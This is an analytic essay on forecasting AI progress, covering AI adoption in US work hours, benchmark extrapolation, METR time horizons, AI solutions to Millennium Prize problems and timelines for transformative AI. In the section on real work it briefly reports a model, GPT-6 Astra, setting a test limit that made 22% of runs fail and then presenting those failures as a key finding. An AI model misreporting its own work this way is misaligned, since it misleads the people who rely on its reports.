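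The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, makes regular forecasts. Its median forecasts for the share of US work hours assisted by AI were 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, as listed in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a question on a play-money betting site. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the measured share at the end of 2025 as 5.7%, and counts this among many cases, including AI companies' revenue, in which forecasters were too cautious.

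The panel did forecast too low a share, but it overestimated growth. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the survey showed the experts a starting value of 2% for late 2024. The researchers who produced that estimate later revised its midpoint to 4.1%. The experts therefore expected the share to double to 4% in about a year, but it rose by about 40%. If they had seen the revised starting value, many would surely have forecast more than 4%, and a panel that still expected doubling would have forecast about 8%, which would have been too high. The low forecast is therefore poor evidence that experts underestimate how fast AI spreads.

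The 2030 forecast needs the same care, because experts may have reached 18% in different ways. One who multiplied the share at the time by nine would have said 37% from the revised base, while one who pictured how people will work in 2030 might have given the same answer. Reaching 18% by the end of 2030 from the 6.3% measured in spring 2026 takes growth of 26% a year. The recent pace is about 33%, so the forecast now implies a modest slowdown.

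The panel was also unsure. Its median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9% in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. If the share merely keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, it will pass 9% in early 2028.

### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to change the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products, persuading people to use them and reorganising firms around them. Faster progress in methods does not speed up this work by the same amount. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and production lines, which took about forty years. Where mistakes are dangerous,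 as in hospitals, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

Medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI at a rate of 17%, compared with the 61% predicted from what AI can do. Equitable Growth links such gaps to sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that differences in adoption within and between the US and European countries are closely correlated with how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use. The models on sale in these countries are largely the same, so institutions must matter. Even in computer and mathematical jobs, AI assisted only 15% of work hours in spring 2026.

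Many economists expect the same lag. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists separately about AI's abilities and about the economy. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress in abilities by 2030, yet most forecast economic growth close to its historical trend. Slow adoption was among their reasons.

Those who expect AI to break the historical pattern point out that nobody has to rebuild a factory to use it. It runs on computers and phones that people already own, and when a company improves its model, every user gets the improvement at once. Workers can also start using AI without waiting for their employers. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* mentions a news report that nearly half of US employees use AI tools their employers have banned. Wagener (2025), in *2025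 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, calls generative AI the most rapidly adopted general-purpose technology in history. The source is a technology industry association, and the claim fits overall use better than use at work, where generative AI has spread only about as fast as the personal computer did.

Cheap access explains why so many people have tried AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how much work changes. A better reply to them is that agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could speed up adoption. If an agent can take over a job the way a contractor would, a firm doesn't first have to teach its staff a new tool or redesign their jobs. Somebody still has to give the agent access to the firm's systems, check the results and take the blame for errors. How much agents speed up adoption therefore depends on how much checking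 they need, and on whether new firms built around agents can take customers from older ones.

Programmers were among the first to use agents, so their hours should show an effect early. In computer and mathematical jobs, the AI-assisted share of hours rose from 9.7% to 15.1% in the half-year to spring 2026, a pace that would more than double it in a year. But the share had fallen from 11.9% to 9.7% in the previous half-year, and over the whole 18 months it grew by about 40% a year, not much faster than in the workforce as a whole. Another year of data would show whether the latest rise was noise.

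### What each side implies for 2027 and 2028

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about decades, so we have to infer figures for the next two years from it. A natural reading is that the share of hours that are AI-assisted keeps rising by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The opposite view could be that agents make this share double every year.

| Share of US work hours assisted by AI | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
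|---|---|---|
| Same gain in percentage points each year | 9% | 10% |
| Same percentage growth each year | 10% | 13% |
| Doubling every year | 19% | 39% |

LEAP's forecast of 8% for 2027 is close to what the first row implies for the middle of that year. Todd, who is on the panel, forecast 12%, which would require growth of about 50% a year. Traders on the play-money site thought 5% to 10% was the most likely range for 2027, but they put the chance of a share above 15% at more than one in four.

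The first two rows differ too little at the end of 2027 for a survey this rough to tell them apart. A share near 20% would be strong evidence against the slow view. A share near 9% would be weaker evidence against the fast one, because the survey asks how long people spend actively using AI. Someone who gives an agent instructions for ten minutes and leaves it to work all afternoon would count as using AI for only ten minutes. If agents start to act as workers, this series could level off while AI does more of the work.

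Employment is a useful check, since firms would notice if agents were replacing staff. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.0% of American firms told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase. Two years earlier the figures were 2.6% and 2.8%. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years and to raise productivity by 1.4%. These executives, who will make many of the decisions about adoption, are forecasting slow diffusion through 2028. If the share of firms reporting AI-related job cuts rises from 2% to 10% by then, they will probably have underestimated agents, regardless of what the work-hours series shows.

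## Are benchmark scores and capability milestones trends or events?

How much work AI takes over depends partly on how fast the models improve. Developers usually measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A forecaster can extrapolate a benchmark score for a year or so, but the answer depends heavily on the scale and the starting point. Indices that combine many benchmarks are steadier. Named milestones, such as the proof of a famous theorem, are much closer to events than to trends. In 2026, AI reached some that forecasters had expected to take a decade or more.

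### Extrapolating a score that stops at 100%

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve. At first models can solve only the easiest questions, so the score hardly moves. It climbs quickly once they can solve questions of typical difficulty, then slows when only the hardest remain. A forecast that extends the steep middle of the curve in a straight line soon exceeds 100%.

The remedy is to extrapolate the log-odds of the score:

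log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6, so the log-odds can keep rising while the score stays below 100%. A log-odds value *x* corresponds to a score of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 18.5%, or from 90% to 94.8%. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as if it were a rise from 10% to 12%.

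FrontierMath is a set of difficult maths problems that typically take a specialist several hours (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). When it came out in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 25.2%. The top score was 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 wanted to predict the score nine months later from two scores, the latest one and one from the end of 2024. The log-odds of 40.7% are −0.38.

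| Score at end of 2024 | Its log-odds | Rise during 2025 | Forecast log-odds, end of September 2026 | Forecast score | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.89 | 3.52 | −0.38 + 0.75 × 3.52 = 2.26 | 91% | 70% |
| 25.2% | −1.09 | 0.71 | −0.38 + 0.75 × 0.71 = 0.15 | 54% | 52% |

The choice of baseline changes the forecast from 54% to 91%, even though the two baselines are only weeks apart. o3 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who starts from 25.2% treats the jump from reasoning models as a one-off, while one who starts from 2% assumes that more such jumps will follow. The second assumption was more accurate here, but a forecaster at the end of 2025 had no firm reason to choose it.

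### Were the FrontierMath scores comparable?

The 94% and the earlier scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Before that, a model could lose the point for a correct solution if the official answer was wrong. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the corrections raised all scores but left the ranking of models much the same.

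If errors in the test kept models from scoring above some ceiling *c*, the forecaster should use ln(score ÷ (*c* − score)). In the extreme case, all the faulty problems were impossible to get right, so the ceiling was 58% and a score of 40.7% was 70% of the maximum. With that correction, the line from 2% gives 98% for September 2026 and the line from 25.2% gives 84%, so the actual 94% falls between them. Fixing the test could therefore account for up to about 40% of the apparent rise in log-odds during 2026.

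The early score of 25.2% also came from only 180 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru. In addition, OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see most of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked whether this access helped OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. On the main set, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is little evidence that access explains the scores.

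At 94%, FrontierMath can no longer show much progress. Anyone who wants to forecast 2028 needs a measure that does not run out.

### Indices that join many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put easy and hard tests on a single scale. They assume that each model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which is steeper when its questions are similar in difficulty. The log-odds of a model's score are then

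log-odds = *α*(*C* − *D*)

This formula also justifies the FrontierMath method, because if capability rises in a straight line, so do the log-odds on every benchmark. No model has to be tested on every benchmark. If some models were tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one, their scores show how much harder the newer one is, and a chain of such overlaps connects models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

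The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method but a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 166 (Barry and Lee, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). If the top score kept rising at its recent pace of 14 points a year, it would reach about 184 at the end of 2027. It would reach 174 at 6 points a year, the pace Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models, and 202 if the recent pace doubled.

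One number can't describe every skill. Barry and Lee also calculated separate indices for maths and software engineering. Astra scored a record 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A new test on which every model does badly is also hard to place on the scale, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

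*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, but nothing guarantees that ten more index points always represent the same improvement in ability. If so, a steady rise in the index doesn't show that progress is constant. Forecasters can still predict the index, but they can't easily say what a model with a score of 184 could do, except that it would lead Astra by slightly more points than Astra leads GPT-5.

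### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture. It hires professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% **time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, at which it would succeed half the time. For a task that takes a person *t* hours, METR in effect fits

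log-odds of success = *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours, or do everything a person can do in that time. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results, which is not true of most jobs.

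The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated growth rate depends on where the fit begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times in this table. The last column extrapolates ten months ahead from the 5.3 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Implied horizon, late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
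| Since 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 26 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 55 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that by September GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the trends fitted to recent data predicted this better than the trend fitted to the long record. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

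That measurement had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The old task set had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR considered any reading above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks, so comparing Astra's result with the table is only a rough check.

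The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor adds a constant to the logarithm of the horizon, so it does not change the slope, which determines the doubling time.

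Multiplying task length by the same factor may still not increase difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth in that period may come from measuring progress by how long tasks take people. This can't explain growth since then, because the leading models were already past 30 minutes.

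### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Most of these measures have risen faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted the following months. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and a combined maths index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

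The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on that setting. It also had only about a year of earlier data, so a break would have been hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover coding and maths, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers. These three do not independently confirm a general speed-up, because they test similar skills in many of the same models.

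Ho and colleagues also found a break, in April 2024, after which scores on their capability scale rose 1.95 times as fast. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but its results call for some caution because it also detected a speed-up in 38% of the simulated series that had none. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts is better evidence, and together the two results make a break in the trend for coding and maths very likely.

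The break made forecasts based on the old trend far too low. Extending the 6-point yearly pace from September 2024 would have given a 13-point rise in the index by November 2026, but at 14 points a year it rose about 30. Todd recalls that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two, a sensible hedge that turned out to be too slow.

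There may have been a second break. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's capabilities advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, measured on an internal version of the Epoch index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

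Epoch AI's public index, however, has kept rising along the same straight line. Both findings could be true if Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of that year, or if its best internal models are much more capable than those it sells. A forecaster should keep the 14-point pace as the central case for 2027 and set a wider range above it than below.

### The Millennium Prize problems

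In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Six were still open at the start of 2026. In September OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. P versus NP is still open.

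Forecasters had expected a much longer wait:

| Who forecast | Forecast | Implied chance per year, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 | 2% |
| LEAP panel | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
| Metaculus | Median of 2035 | 7% |

Todd, who reports the researchers' median, had himself given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86.

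The researchers' question gave a Millennium problem only as an example, so AI could also have satisfied it by solving some other long-standing problem. That made it the easier target, yet it got the latest date. LEAP's question also counted AI that substantially helped people to find a solution, so it covers the Riemann hypothesis however much of the proof was the AI's own work. A stricter question could depend on how the mathematicians and the AI divided the work. Solving half of the Yang–Mills problem would probably not count under any of these wordings. A question that requires the prize to be awarded can't resolve as yes until late 2028, because the institute waits at least two years after publication.

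None of these differences can explain why the forecasts were so far off. At LEAP's 6% a year, one early solution would have been a mild surprise. The chance of two in the same year would have been less than one in 500 if the solutions were independent. They weren't, because each new generation of models could attempt all the problems, and rare events that share a cause tend to happen together.

That shared cause, general mathematical ability, was fairly predictable. Epoch AI's maths index had risen in a straight line since reasoning models arrived, and broader counts of AI's contribution to mathematics were rising too. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new maths papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August.

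To get from the index to a date for one problem, a forecaster also needs to know how hard the problem is for AI:

years until solved = (difficulty of the problem − current capability) ÷ points gained per year

At 14 points a year, misjudging the difficulty by 28 points moves the date by two years. Forecasters can estimate a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models that solve part of it, but an unsolved problem has no such scores. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. The gap turned out to be small, which he could not have learned from the FrontierMath scores. Nor could anyone have used the index to predict that Navier–Stokes would be solved before the Riemann hypothesis, or that P versus NP would remain unsolved after both.

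In 2025, someone who trusted the maths trend could have forecast that AI would probably solve some famous problems within a few years, but not which one it would solve in which month. That would have required knowing which problems a company would choose to work on and when it would publish, as well as how difficult each problem was.

### Does a higher score mean more useful work?

An index can rise steadily while models remain unable to do most jobs. Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that in October the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about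 the models it was testing.

In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied at the top of the Epoch index, so the index would have been a poor guide to choosing between them for this work. This was a small test at one organisation, but METR found a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

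Arithmetic explains part of the gap. If a piece of work has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90%. Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern roughly holds. A model can improve for years with little effect on how often its work is acceptable, and then become useful quite quickly. Epoch AI has already dropped one task, making basic charts, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time. The organisation now partly automates that work.

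The date when AI can take over a particular task is therefore event-like, while the share of many tasks it can do should be easier to extrapolate. The Remote Labor Index measures such a share, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and that Claude Fable 5 later managed 15.8%. That is a rise of 2.0 in log-odds, and another rise of the same size would bring the share to 58%. With only two data points, though, this forecast depends on its baseline as heavily as the FrontierMath forecast did.

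## Will transformative AI arrive by a trend crossing a threshold or by a breakthrough?

Published forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did, range from 2027 to the next century. Much of the disagreement is about what the date depends on. On the input view, AI's abilities grow with the resources companies put in, so transformative AI arrives when a steady trend crosses a threshold. On the missing-idea view, today's methods lack something essential, and trends can't show when someone will discover it. On the feedback view, AI has begun to speed up AI research, which makes the trend steeper. The evidence for feedback became much stronger in late 2026, though most of it comes from one company. Even so, the date is far harder to forecast than the trends it partly depends on.

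### Dividing the distance by the speed

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the classic statement of the input view. She estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model from biological comparisons. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, and the nervous systems of all animals performed something like 10⁴¹ during evolution. Cotra put most of her probability between those figures. She then projected budgets, chip prices and improvements in algorithms to reach a median arrival date of 2050, which she revised to 2040 two years later.

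Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, replaced the single threshold with a gradual rise in the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do as compute grows. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of these tasks to all of them. The model also has automated research speeding up AI progress, so it combines the input and feedback views.

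So does the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in December 2025. In the model, AI first automates coding and then the judgment researchers use to choose experiments, after which it improves itself quickly. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

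*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple way to date that milestone. It assumes that uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, grows so that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

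Every forecast of this kind rests on the same division:

years until arrival = distance to the threshold ÷ growth per year

Suppose the threshold is 6 orders of magnitude away, give or take 2, and the trend advances by 1 order of magnitude a year. Arrival is then 6 years away, give or take 2. If the trend is half as fast, arrival is 12 years away, give or take 4, so a slower trend makes the date later and more uncertain.

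If the errors in the distance *D* and the growth rate *r* are independent and fairly small, the variance of the arrival date is roughly

(*σ*_D ÷ *r*)² + (*D* × *σ*_r ÷ *r*²)²

where each *σ* is the typical error of the quantity beside it. With a 10% error in the growth rate, the example gives 2² + 0.6², or a typical error of 2.1 years. Perfect knowledge of the growth rate would reduce that only to 2.0. Years of careful work on the trend would hardly improve the forecast, because nearly all the uncertainty is about where the threshold lies.

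Cotra's two biological figures are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Training compute has recently grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and at that rate it would take 24 years to get from the lower figure to the higher one. Leading models passed the lower figure by about 2022 without transforming the economy, which rules out the earliest dates but does little to narrow the remaining range.

Kokotajlo's forecast has a different weak point, its estimate of the present uplift. Raising the uplift at the milestone from 20 to 32, as the full model does, delays the milestone by less than four months. Starting from a present uplift of 1.04 delays it by two years, to spring 2030. Kokotajlo thinks the lowest plausible figure is about 1.04, the bottom of the range found in a METR study, though METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

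### Could a missing idea decide the date?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds "world models". He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text will not learn how the physical world works, or how to plan in it, however much compute it gets. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable on anything far from their training data and need explicit symbolic reasoning as well. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns as part of his work on AI safety, expects somebody to find an approach closer to the brain's. In essays from 2025 he argued that it might then take very little further research to get from an unimpressive system to one far beyond human ability.

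People who usually trust trends can still think that transformative AI would require a breakthrough to arrive by a particular date. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that most ways of fully automating AI research before 2028 would involve a fairly large breakthrough that departed from the trend.

Past breakthroughs have affected trends differently. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that it cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of between 3 and 46. Algorithmic improvements as a whole halved that compute about every eight months, so the transformer's contribution equalled one to four years of ordinary progress. That would look like a small jump on a chart covering several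 decades. Reasoning models, by contrast, more than doubled the slope of Epoch AI's index.

The slope of a fitted trend reflects the average effect of the ideas people had during the period the data cover. Extrapolating it means assuming that ideas of similar value will keep coming at a similar rate, which is often reasonable. But extrapolation can't account for an idea worth far more than any in the record, or for a limit that current methods have not reached yet.

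If transformative AI depends on missing ideas, how far away it is is also unknown. Suppose ideas as important as reasoning models arrive at random, once every five years on average. The median wait is then about 3.5 years if transformative AI needs one more such idea, and about 13 years if it needs three. Nobody knows how to count the ideas still missing, so this calculation is no more precise than Cotra's.

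AI has already passed some of the limits that sceptics predicted. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast AI's progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". OpenAI announced its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months later. This counts against the sceptics' view, but mathematics suits current methods unusually well because a computer can check a proof. The sceptics' case is stronger for work that nobody can check automatically, such as the office tasks on which no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in November.

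### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including every developer's models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

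A speed-up alone would not show that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress was 1.9 times as fast overall and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

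That is a bigger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute for experiments. But the 80% is a judgment based largely on redacted evidence, and much of the unredacted evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

OpenAI measures something narrower. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI followed this with estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

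| Tasks, by the time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If the log-odds of both rates keep rising at the same pace, both will reach 90% in early 2028, close to OpenAI's target date. This extrapolation is fragile because it uses two readings of each rate, and because the set of tasks probably isn't fixed, since researchers can give agents harder work as the agents improve.

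The averages also don't show how much success varies by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing the code that serves models to users. This unevenness limits the total speed-up. For example, if a fifth of research has to stay at human speed, research overall can go at most five times as fast, even if agents do everything else instantly. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, but that the company still considers people central to AI development.

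Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A month later, its new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) as a reason for the recent gains of Google's Gemini models, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). He was explaining a recovery, since SemiAnalysis had written in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab.

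Both statements could be true. As easy improvements run out, a company may need more research effort each year just to keep progress on a straight line, and AI could be supplying the extra effort. AI's help would then prevent a delay without bringing the arrival date forward. October's measurements are better evidence than a remark in an interview, so Google's case still counts somewhat against a general speed-up.

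If AI does speed up progress, the projected arrival dates change a good deal. The last column below assumes that progress starts at 1 order of magnitude a year and that its pace doubles every two years.

| Distance to threshold, in orders of magnitude | Years at a steady 1 a year | Years at a steady 0.5 a year | Years if the pace doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 3.2 |
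| 8 | 8 | 16 | 3.8 |

With acceleration, the dates span 1.3 years instead of four, so not knowing the threshold matters much less. The main uncertainty is whether the acceleration lasts, which depends on bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but a doubling every two years has to last longer than that. People who agree about what AI can do can still disagree about whether the acceleration will last. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters partly because it was unclear what good scores on research tasks would imply for the pace of progress.

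Acceleration would also shorten the wait for missing ideas, unless coming up with such ideas is the part of research that AI can't do. If research went three times as fast, the 13-year wait for three ideas would fall to about four and a half years.

### What the published dates refer to

The dates are hard to compare because forecasters define the threshold differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which asked 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones. The researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second milestone should follow soon after the first. The 69-year gap suggests that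 the respondents were reacting to the wording rather than reporting settled beliefs.

The next AI Impacts survey was conducted in December 2024 and published in 2026. Its median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem was about 2054, which was already wrong by the time the survey came out. This is a reason to give less weight to researchers' other distant dates.

The LEAP panel answered a more careful question in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The question also required most of the panel to agree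 that such a system existed.

The AI Futures Project uses yet another set of thresholds. Its forecasts are also conditional on companies going as fast as they technically can, or at least on no substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas LEAP's dates include any delay from regulation. The table's spring figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and its November figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

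| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
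| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

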